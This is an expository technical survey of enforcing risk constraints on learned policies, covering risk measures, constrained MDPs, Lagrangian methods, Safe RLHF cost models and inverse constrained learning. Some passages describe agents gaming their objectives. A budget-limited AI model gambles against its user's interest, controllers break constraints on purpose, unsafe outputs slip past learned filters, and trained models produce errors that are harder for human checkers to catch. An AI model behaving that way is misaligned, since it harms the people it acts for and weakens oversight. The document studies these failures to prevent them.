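# Enforcing risk constraints on learned policies: constrained optimisation, compliance checks and regret

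## Policies, risk measures and limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has received more reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for each situation. People who want to put a policy in charge of a vehicle, a power grid or a course of treatment usually want it to keep some risk low as well as achieve a high reward. The requirement to keep a risk low is called a *risk constraint*.

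Enforcing a risk constraint first requires choosing which measure of risk to limit. Risk has several exact definitions, and the riskier of two policies under one definition can be the safer under another. All of these definitions start from the same model of sequential decisions.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by finite sets of states and actions, a reward for each step, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the actions might be the streets it can turn into.

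A policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. More general policies may also depend on the time, or on everything that has happened so far. A policy is deterministic if it never randomises. Grand-Clément points out that randomised policies can be awkward in practice because, in healthcare for example, somebody has to explain to practitioners why part of the decision was random.

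An *episode* is one run of the process from a starting state to the end, such as one delivery. If it lasts $H$ steps and earns the reward $r_t$ at step $t$, its total reward is

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t .$$

For tasks with no natural end, the reward at step $t$ is usually multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite. The standard aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$. But the total is random, so the same policy can produce a high total in one run and a low total in another.

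Each step has a *cost* $c_t$, which measures risky behaviour separately from the reward. The costs in an episode add up to a loss, $Z = \sum_t c_t$. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues against subtracting large penalties from the reward instead, because carelessly chosen penalties can produce irrational behaviour and because it becomes hard to tell what the algorithm is ultimately optimising.

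During training, the policy keeps changing and the program explores, meaning it takes actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Exploration can be expensive or dangerous in the real world, so, as Rigter notes, training usually takes place in a simulator. (An alternative is to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, with no new exploration.) The finished policy is then used where its losses are real. Its results are uncertain for two reasons. First, the simulator may be inaccurate, an error that more data can reduce. Second, outcomes vary by chance from one episode to the next, even in a perfect simulator, and no amount of data removes this variation. The risk measures below summarise the second kind of uncertainty, but they are also affected by the first when they are computed from an inaccurate model.

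### One number for a distribution of losses

A *risk measure* is a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number. The formulas here follow *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), where $Z$ is a loss, so smaller values are better.

The simplest is the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, in which each possible loss counts in proportion to its probability. *Value at risk* (VaR) is a quantile. For a tail fraction $\alpha$, such as 0.05, it is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

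$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : \mathbb{P}(Z \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The definition that works for every distribution is an optimisation over a threshold $s$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{s}\left\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-s,\,0)] \right\}.$$

The value at risk (VaR) is a threshold that attains the minimum, so CVaR equals VaR plus $1/\alpha$ times the expected excess over VaR. CVaR is the mean at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0.

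Some authors label the same quantities by confidence level, so "CVaR at 95%" means $\alpha = 0.05$ in the formulas above. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives 0.95 and 0.99 as typical choices. Other authors, including Grand-Clément, measure the risk of a reward, so the bad tail is the lower one and the inequalities are reversed.

Two example policies illustrate how much the measures can differ. The risky policy loses 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses nothing, while the steady policy always loses 10.

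The expected loss of the risky policy is $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. Its value at risk at 95% is 0, because its loss is 0 in 95% of cases. Its CVaR at the same level is $0 + \frac{1}{0.05} \times 5 = 100$. For the steady policy, all three numbers are 10. The risky policy is therefore the better choice by expected loss or value at risk, but the worse choice by CVaR.

The tail fraction $\alpha$ matters as much as the choice of measure. When $\alpha$ is at least 0.05, the CVaR of the risky policy is $5/\alpha$, which gives 50 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10 at $\alpha = 0.5$. A person who compares the two policies by their average over the worst half of cases is therefore indifferent between them.

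The example shows several weaknesses of value at risk. If the large loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the value at risk would still be 0. If its probability were 0.051 instead of 0.05, the value at risk would jump to 100, while the mean would barely change. If two copies of the risky policy run independently, each has a value at risk of 0, but the chance that neither suffers a loss is only $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. Value at risk is therefore not subadditive, meaning that the risk of a sum can be more than the sum of the risks. The CVaR of the pair is 105, well under the 200 that the two separate figures add up to. Subadditivity is one of four axioms that define a *coherent* risk measure, and CVaR satisfies them all. The other three are that a loss which is larger in every case has at least as large a risk, that adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same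 amount to the risk, and that scaling the loss scales the risk.

Many papers define CVaR with a shorthand that can give the wrong value. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the value at risk. For the risky policy, the value at risk is 0 and every outcome is at least 0, so the shorthand gives the mean, 5, when the correct CVaR is 100. (Their algorithm averages over quantiles, which avoids the problem.) Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the error to distributions in which a single outcome has positive probability. They correct it by counting only as much of that probability as is needed to fill the tail. In the example, the large loss fills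 the 5% tail by itself, so none of the zero outcomes are counted.

The *entropic risk measure* has no cut-off. It weights every loss exponentially, with a parameter $\beta > 0$ for the degree of caution:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right].$$

For small $\beta$, the entropic risk is close to the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) gives the two extremes, which in terms of losses are the expected loss as $\beta$ goes to 0 and the worst case as $\beta$ grows without bound. The ranking of the two policies flips at a $\beta$ of about 0.014.

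| Risk measure | Risky policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 10 |
| Value at risk at 95% | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR at 95% | 100 | 10 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 0.01$ | 8.2 | 10 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 0.1$ | 70.1 | 10 |

A $\beta$ of 0.01 is hard to explain in plain words, whereas "the worst 5% of cases" needs no explanation. The entropic measure is also not coherent, because changing the units of loss does not change the risk in proportion. Wang and Chapman give the example of a loss that is 1 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.8. At $\beta = 1$, doubling every loss raises the risk to 3.81, but twice the original risk is 3.73. The entropic measure is easier to compute with, because a program can optimise it by looking only at the current state, while CVaR of a total loss generally requires some record of what has happened so far. In Wang and Chapman's simulations of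 a stormwater system, with code they had not tuned for speed, the entropic measure took 10 minutes and CVaR took 136 hours, both on 30 processor cores.

All of this treats the loss of a whole episode as one random number, which makes the measure *static*. A *nested* risk measure works step by step instead. With losses $Z_0$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ at three successive steps, it has the form

$$\rho_0\big(Z_0 + \rho_1(Z_1 + \rho_2(Z_2))\big),$$

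where each $\rho_t$ is a risk measure that applies to whatever remains uncertain at step $t$. Rigter has a small example with two steps, two equally likely branches at each, and four possible endings, of which the worst two cost 4 and 2. Static CVaR over the worst half of episodes is the average of those two, 3. Nested CVaR takes the worst half at every step, which here means the worse branch both times, and gives 4. Applying a 50% tail twice has picked out the worst quarter of the endings. Nested measures can therefore be a good deal more cautious than their stated tail fraction suggests. Their attraction has to do with time consistency, the property that a plan optimal and permitted at the start remains so at every later point it can reach.

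### From a measure to a limit

Any of these measures becomes a constraint once somebody adds a limit $d$, the most of it that is allowed. The usual choice is the expected loss, and the result is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP):

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \le d .$$

Much of the reason for this choice is that expectations of sums are easy to handle. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, object that such a limit does not directly control rare episodes with a very high cost. With a limit of 5, for example, the risky policy above complies and the steady one does not. The limit does give some indirect control when costs cannot be negative, since an expected loss of at most 1 then means that a loss of 100 or more happens in at most 1% of episodes. That is weak protection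 if a loss of 100 is a fatal crash.

McCarthy and colleagues test their method on a maze with the same structure. A short path earns more reward and incurs less cost on average, but carries a small probability of a cost far above the limit. A long path has a fixed cost within the limit. A learner under a limit on average cost takes the short path.

A *chance constraint* puts the limit on a probability:

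$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(Z \le d) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The loss must stay within $d$ in all but a fraction $\delta$ of episodes. This is the same condition as $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(Z) \le d$, so it also ignores how large the losses are within the permitted fraction. With $d = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the risky policy again complies, while the steady one exceeds the limit in every episode.

An optimiser can even exploit the permitted failures. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that violate the constraint deliberately, because doing so can lower the running cost. In its simplest test environment, episodes that broke the constraint had an average running cost of 0.96, against 16.38 for episodes that kept it. When the paper changed the problem to count only the performance of safe episodes, the averages were 6.85 for unsafe episodes and 16.23 for safe ones. This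 removed much of the advantage of breaking the constraint without raising the running cost of safe episodes.

The term "chance-constrained MDP" has a second meaning. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that some authors use it for problems in which the costs or rewards themselves are uncertain parameters, and the probability concerns those parameters, not the loss accumulated over an episode.

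### A robot with two routes

A very small CMDP is enough to compare ways of enforcing a limit. A delivery robot starts each episode at a depot and chooses one of two routes:

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 |

The cost might represent the danger to pedestrians on a busy street. The average cost per delivery must not exceed 1, but the cost of a single delivery can. The robot has a decision to make in only one state, where it chooses between two actions, so a policy is a single number, the probability of taking the fast route.

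A designer can enforce a requirement like this one in three ways. The first is to change the training objective so that the limit is part of the problem that training solves. The second is to leave the objective alone but limit the strength of optimisation, deliberately stopping short of the policy that scores highest. The third is to test the finished policy with a *compliance check*, which determines whether it may be used at all. With any of these methods, the designer needs to know how much reward is lost through enforcement, which the literature measures as regret. The designer also needs to know whether a policy that meets the requirement at the start still meets it when checked again halfway through.

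## Risk requirements that are hard to write down

The limit for the delivery robot was easy to state because the example gave a cost for each route. In practice, often nobody can supply those costs. People may not know how to turn what they care about into a cost. The rule may concern intent, causes or the order of events, which a cost for each step does not record. People may be unable to tell good results from bad ones. Or the agent, meaning the program that follows the policy, may not bear all the losses it causes the person it acts for. These problems need different remedies. For example, human judgements can stand in for a missing cost, but not where people misjudge the results.

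### Nobody knows the cost function

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a home-care robot that reminds a person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly is simple to design, but the quickest order may not suit the person, who expects breakfast after the shower on most days, medication after breakfast except on fasting days, and time to linger over coffee. It is unclear how large the penalty for interrupting the coffee should be.

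Makarova and Abbas use the reward for the tasks and state the norms in a logic of obligation. A typical statement is that, with probability at least 0.5, the robot eventually reaches its goal and avoids a pit on the way. This removes the need to give each norm a value in the reward, but someone still has to list the norms and choose the probabilities. They note that in engineering such thresholds often come from the failure rates of components. There are no comparable data for setting thresholds on norms such as table manners.

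### Rules about intent, causation and conduct over time

Laws are already written down, but many of them do not fit the form of a cost for each state and action. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by what a program would need to know in order to obey them. The main types are these:

| Type of law | Example | What a program needs to know |
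|---|---|---|
| State restriction | Drive below 30 miles per hour in town | The current state |
| Caused state | Do not create or contribute to a disorderly market | Whether its own actions caused the state |
| Action sequence | Careless driving | Its past actions |
| Inchoate offence (a step towards a harm that need not happen) | Attempted murder | The likely future |
| Intent | Spoofing, which is placing market orders with the intent to cancel them | The purpose of the action |

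Most research on safe reinforcement learning has dealt with state restrictions. The other types take more work to implement. Suppose a rule bars the delivery robot from using the busy street on two deliveries in a row. Whether the fast route breaks the rule now depends on the previous delivery, so the designer has to add that delivery's route to the state. For a rule about the last ten deliveries, the robot needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states instead of one. Ashton warns that this approach becomes inefficient when there are many such rules.

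Testing for causation requires a model of what would have happened if the program had acted differently. A market can become disorderly for reasons unrelated to a trading program, and a learner that is penalised every time will learn poorly because it cannot prevent most of those events. Intent is even harder to specify, because two traders can place and cancel exactly the same orders, one lawfully and the other not, and any cost function that depends only on states and actions will treat them alike. Ashton proposes that an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent aims at or desires it. The values a learner assigns to states give some evidence of what it aims at, but a court might not accept this definition, since lawyers have deliberately left intent undefined.

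### People cannot reliably judge the output

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied false statements by models that describe images. Volunteers can easily reject the claim that a visibly cloudy sky is clear, but they struggle with the claim that a boat is wooden. The researchers trained one model by rewarding only correct answers, and its accuracy on the hard-to-check questions rose from 33% to 57%. But when ten people judged 100 erroneous descriptions from each version of the model, they caught 70% of the original's errors and only 60% of the trained version's. This may be partly because training removed many of the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. Either way, a person approving outputs by eye is a less reliable check on the trained model than on the original.

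Pang and colleagues then added a limit on a risk that weights each error by how hard it is to notice:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{the model is wrong on question } i),$$

where $a_i$ is the share of people who judged item $i$ correctly. With this limit, accuracy on the hard questions rose to 65%, and people caught 77.2% of the remaining errors. The limit that worked best in validation was 0.1, while the three models that the researchers trained this way had risks of 0.11 to 0.15 on the test set, so it is better to read the limit as a target than as a guarantee. The method also needs a correct answer for every training question. It helps where ordinary people are unreliable but somebody knows the truth.

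### The person and the agent bear different losses

A company can go bankrupt and leave debts. If a trading agent's episode ends at bankruptcy, the debts never enter its total reward, but its owner may still have to pay them. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, turn this into a model. The agent has a budget $b$. Each action leads to an outcome $Y$ with a reward $R(Y)$, which can be negative, and the budget rises or falls by that amount. When the budget reaches zero, the episode ends. The agent therefore cannot lose more than it has, and the reward it optimises is

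$$\tilde R(Y,b) = \max(-b,\ R(Y)).$$

The *principal*, the person for whom the agent acts, bears $R(Y)$ in full.

In their main example, the agent is an AI assistant and the budget is the user's patience. The user can end up very dissatisfied (−100), dissatisfied (−20), neutral (1) or satisfied (10). One round remains and the budget is 10.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Expected reward for the user | Expected reward for the agent |
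|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | Satisfied 90%, dissatisfied 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | Satisfied 95%, very dissatisfied 5% | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer serves the user best, but the agent gives the extreme one because a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10.

When more rounds remain, running out of budget also forfeits future rewards. The value of an action $a$ is then

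$$q(b,a) = \mathbb{E}[\tilde R(Y_a,b)] + \sum_{b'>0}\mathbb{P}(b' \mid b,a)\,v(b'),$$

where $b'$ is the next budget and $v(b')$ is the most that the agent can expect to earn from there. The clipped reward favours gambles, while the sum over future budgets favours survival. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent gambles when its budget is small enough and the end is near enough. With a small budget and a long future it can become too cautious and prefer safe actions to better-paid ones. With a large enough budget it simply takes the action with the highest expected reward, as the principal would want.

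A larger penalty does not help, because a reward of −1,000 is also clipped to −10. The designer can instead raise the reward for other outcomes. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this can rule out a bad outcome if the agent has an alternative that shares no possible outcomes with the action that risks it. In the example, asking for more detail is such an alternative, and a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes the agent choose it. The user then gets 1 instead of the 7 from the moderate answer. To make the agent choose the moderate answer, the designer would have to reward an outcome that only this answer can produce, which here means giving a positive reward for leaving the user dissatisfied. Jarne Ornia and colleagues overlook this option when they write that the worst outcome cannot be ruled out if the agent is unable to ask for detail. If every available action can lead to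 the bad outcome, no change of rewards will exclude it.

Their simulations compute the optimal policy exactly, working backwards from the last step, so they show what a perfect optimiser would do rather than what a learner would find. In one, the agent chooses between a sure gain of 1 and a fair coin that wins or loses 10. The coin is worth 0 on average, so the principal would always refuse it. With a budget of 1 and one round left, the agent can lose only 1, so the coin is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.5$ to it. The optimal policy takes the coin when the budget is low and few rounds remain, and the sure gain otherwise. A randomly generated problem with ten actions showed a similar dependence on budget and horizon.

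The researchers also put the coin game to five language models, with a budget of \$1. Three reasoning models from 2025, allowed to compute for as long as they needed, chose the coin when there were three rounds and the sure dollar when there were ten. When told to answer quickly, they took the sure dollar in the three-round game too, as had two models without extended reasoning. This is weak evidence of a taste for risk, because the prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, and with three rounds the coin is the correct first move (an expected final wealth of \$6.88 against \$6.50). In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the safe choice, but its working counted the last round's loss in full, which is a mistake under the rules. The test does suggest that a model that reasons well enough can find the gap between the stated objective and the principal's interest.

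Even people who face the same losses may want different limits. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that users' attitudes to risk vary widely, and that a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal liability. A limit that suits the user may therefore not suit the developer.

### Cost models trained on human judgements

When people cannot write a cost function but can recognise harm, a program can learn a cost from their judgements. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated harm from helpfulness. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of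 answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The harm judgements trained a *cost model* $C$, which gives each answer a number, positive for harmful and negative for safe. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the training loss is

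$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The comparison term puts the answers in order, and the label terms put each on the correct side of zero. Dai and colleagues then trained the language model for helpfulness under a limit on the average cost. (How training solves such a problem is a matter for the next section.) After three rounds, with fresh judgements in each, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

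The original goal was for every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so the constraint limits the average cost instead. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones. If half the answers have a cost of −4 and half have a cost of 2, the average is −1, so the policy complies with a limit of 0 even though half of its answers are harmful.

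Later work kept the separate cost and changed other parts. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost during text generation.

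*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticises the cost model itself. The model gave a cost of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith. It passed only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model, and experts confirmed 86 of those as safe. The paper's replacement, trained on plain safe and unsafe labels, passed 786, of which experts confirmed 714. About 9% of the answers that passed were unsafe with either model, so the replacement's main benefit was blocking far fewer harmless answers.

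Pandit and colleagues attribute the misclassification of safe answers to the rankings. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that the comparisons can cause a safe answer to be classified as unsafe merely because other answers are safer. But they count each label once, whereas the loss above includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the balance between comparisons and labels does not shift as answers are added. Sensitivity to alarming keywords, which they also report, seems a more likely cause.

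### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes people can neither state a rule nor label violations of it, but an expert can show how to do the task properly. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover an unknown constraint from a known reward and demonstrations by an expert who obeys the constraint. If the expert passes up a course of action that would have earned more, this is evidence that the constraint forbids it, because the expert would otherwise have taken it.

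Suppose the delivery robot has four routes, with rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 3, and the expert always takes the one worth 6. The routes worth 10 and 8 must then be forbidden. The route worth 3 may or may not be, because the expert would never take it in either case. If roadworks close the usual route, the robot cannot tell whether the route worth 3 is allowed. With $n$ such inferior routes, $2^n$ different constraints fit the demonstrations equally well. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works with the whole set of costs that fit the expert's behaviour. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), algorithms more often look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This choice is a convention rather than something learned from the data, and in the example it permits the route worth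 3, even though nobody has tried it.

A limit on average cost is even harder to infer from an expert's demonstrations. If the expert takes a fast route on a quarter of deliveries and the slow route has no cost, the fast route may have a cost of 4 under a limit of 1, or 8 under a limit of 2. If nobody supplies the reward, it is also uncertain, because an expert held back by the limit would behave the same way whether the fast route were worth 10 or 1,000. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when a constraint binds, more reward functions fit the demonstrations than in the unconstrained problem.

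Knowing what the expert avoided narrows the set of possible constraints. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) divided the space into cells and searched for higher-reward paths that the expert had not taken. Every cell on a demonstrated path is safe, and every higher-reward path must contain at least one unsafe cell, though the path alone does not show which. Later methods that used neural networks often had to explore, at the risk of breaking the rule they were trying to learn, or needed recorded data that might include violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs neither exploration nor such data. It uses only the safe demonstrations to learn a local model of how the system moves, then uses the model to generate higher-reward behaviour nearby, which it treats as synthetic examples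 of violations.

This still relies on the expert being close to optimal. If a driver avoids a quick street out of habit, the method will record the street as forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explicitly balance caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps. Ashton doubts that demonstrations are the right source for learning laws, since the rules are already written down and methods that infer a reward from behaviour do not pick up rules about sequences of events.

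### The objection that a stand-in is only a proxy

A learned cost or constraint is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that people had in mind, so a policy trained against it may satisfy the proxy but not the requirement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this divergence as something to measure in each case, since the real target can improve, stagnate or get worse as the proxy improves.

One reply is that a constraint can tolerate errors that would spoil a reward. Training maximises the reward, so the reward model has to rank even the best answers correctly. The cost only has to fall on the correct side of its limit, and training gains nothing by lowering it further. The accuracy figures in *Safe RLHF* fit this reply. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or unsafe, but correctly ranked only 70% of pairs.

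A classifier that separates safe from unsafe answers may be enough for a filter but not for training. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined model, perhaps because the rankings indicate which of two unsafe answers is closer to safe. Pandit and colleagues also trained against a classifier, but people preferred the result to Safe RLHF on harmlessness in 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. They changed the optimisation method as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost model.

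A safety filter with a tiny average error can still fail almost every time when a system chooses among many answers, if the unsafe answers it passes get high rewards. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that samples $N$ answers, discards those that fail a learned safety filter, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. Suppose that 1% of sampled answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever it samples at least one of them, which has probability $1-0.99^N$, or 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. In the paper's experiments with language models, unsafe answers that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one as $N$ grew. The paper also shows that a selection rule that stays close to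 the ordinary mix of passing answers keeps this effect bounded however many samples it draws, but the unsafe answers remain in the mix.

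## Building the limit into training

Training can enforce a limit directly if the limit is part of the problem that training solves. When the limit applies to expected cost and the problem is small enough to write out in full, an exact method has existed for decades. Neural network policies need approximate methods, and limiting rare, very costly episodes requires a different constraint. All these methods need a cost function that somebody has already written or trained.

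### The constrained problem as a linear programme

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the CMDP with any number of costs, each with its own limit. If the sets of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, the best permitted policy can be found with a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits.

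The variables here are *state-action frequencies*. The frequency $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, where a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. With one cost, the programme is

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

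The last line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there, which have probability $\mu(s')$, plus the arrivals from other states. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the frequencies $x(s,a)$, though expected reward is not linear in the policy's probabilities, because an early choice affects which states come later.

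If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, which is one for each state plus one for the limit. Every state that the policy visits needs at least one action with a positive frequency, so only one state can have a second. An optimal policy under a single limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. In an example from *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), the solution randomises at the same single location whether the constraint's tolerance is 0.20 or 0.60, and only the action probabilities there change. Each solution took about 0.002 seconds to compute.

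The randomness can also come from a single draw before the start. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) considers policies that pick a deterministic policy at random and follow it forever. With one constraint on long-run average cost, the best such mixture needs at most two deterministic policies. The limit then holds only on average over the draw, and the policy actually in use may exceed it permanently.

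### Solving the two-route example

The delivery robot has one state, so its programme has two variables that add up to 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $4p$. The limit of 1 gives $p = 1/4$ and a reward of 7. Without the limit the robot would earn 10, so the constraint lowers its reward by 3. If the robot may not randomise, it has to take the slow route every time and earns 6.

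The *Lagrangian* turns the limit into a price. It subtracts the excess cost from the reward, multiplied by a number $\lambda \ge 0$ called the *multiplier*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step. The maximum is an upper bound on the reward of the best permitted policy, because $L$ does not penalise a policy that stays within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this bound as low as possible.

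| $\lambda$ | Fast route, $10 - 4\lambda$ | Slow route | Best choice | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | Fast | 8.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Tie | 7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | Slow | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Slow | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7, at $\lambda = 1$, which is what the best permitted policy earns. The critical multiplier is also the rate at which earnings rise as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lets the robot earn 7.1. For finite CMDPs, it follows from the theory of linear programming that the lowest bound equals the best permitted earnings. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, credit earlier work with showing that this holds much more widely under mild conditions. The usual condition is that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit.

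### Why a fixed penalty is not a constraint

Many designers subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of cost instead of setting a limit, which amounts to choosing $\lambda$ in advance. For the robot, no fixed penalty singles out the best permitted policy, which takes the fast route a quarter of the time. A penalty of 0.99 produces a policy that always takes the fast route, at four times the permitted cost, while a penalty of 1.01 produces one that never takes it. At exactly 1, every value of $p$ scores the same, so training won't reliably stop at a quarter.

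Neural networks show similar jumps. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, it learned to maximise reward but violated the safety limit heavily, while a penalty of 5 kept violations low but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which even a tie does not help. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$ when $c$ is below 1, which breaks the constraint, and 0 when $c$ is above 1, which meets the constraint but leaves $\cos x$ at its maximum. At $c = 1$ the two endpoints tie, and $\arcsin \epsilon$ scores worse than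 both. The same problem arises for the robot if it may not randomise and has a third route that lies below the line between the other two, say with a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 1. No penalty selects that route, although it is the best permitted choice.

A suitable penalty exists in convex problems, and it picks out a single answer if returns diminish smoothly, but finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. A search over penalties took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of that target, whereas a constrained method needs one. They also argue that penalties make requirements easy to relax unnoticed, because lowering a coefficient can look like routine tuning, while raising a stated limit is a visible decision. They accept penalties for soft preferences and concede that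 a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, makes a stronger claim about hard constraints, meaning those that permit no violations. SARC is a design for controlling AI agents that use software tools, and its first proposition is that in some settings no finite penalty guarantees that every reward-maximising policy obeys a hard constraint. In the supporting example, a safe action earns 0. A risky action earns $G$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise breaks the rule, at a penalty of $M$. The agent prefers the risky action whenever

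$$(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon M > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \epsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

With $G = 10$ and $M = 990$, the agent takes any risk below 1%.

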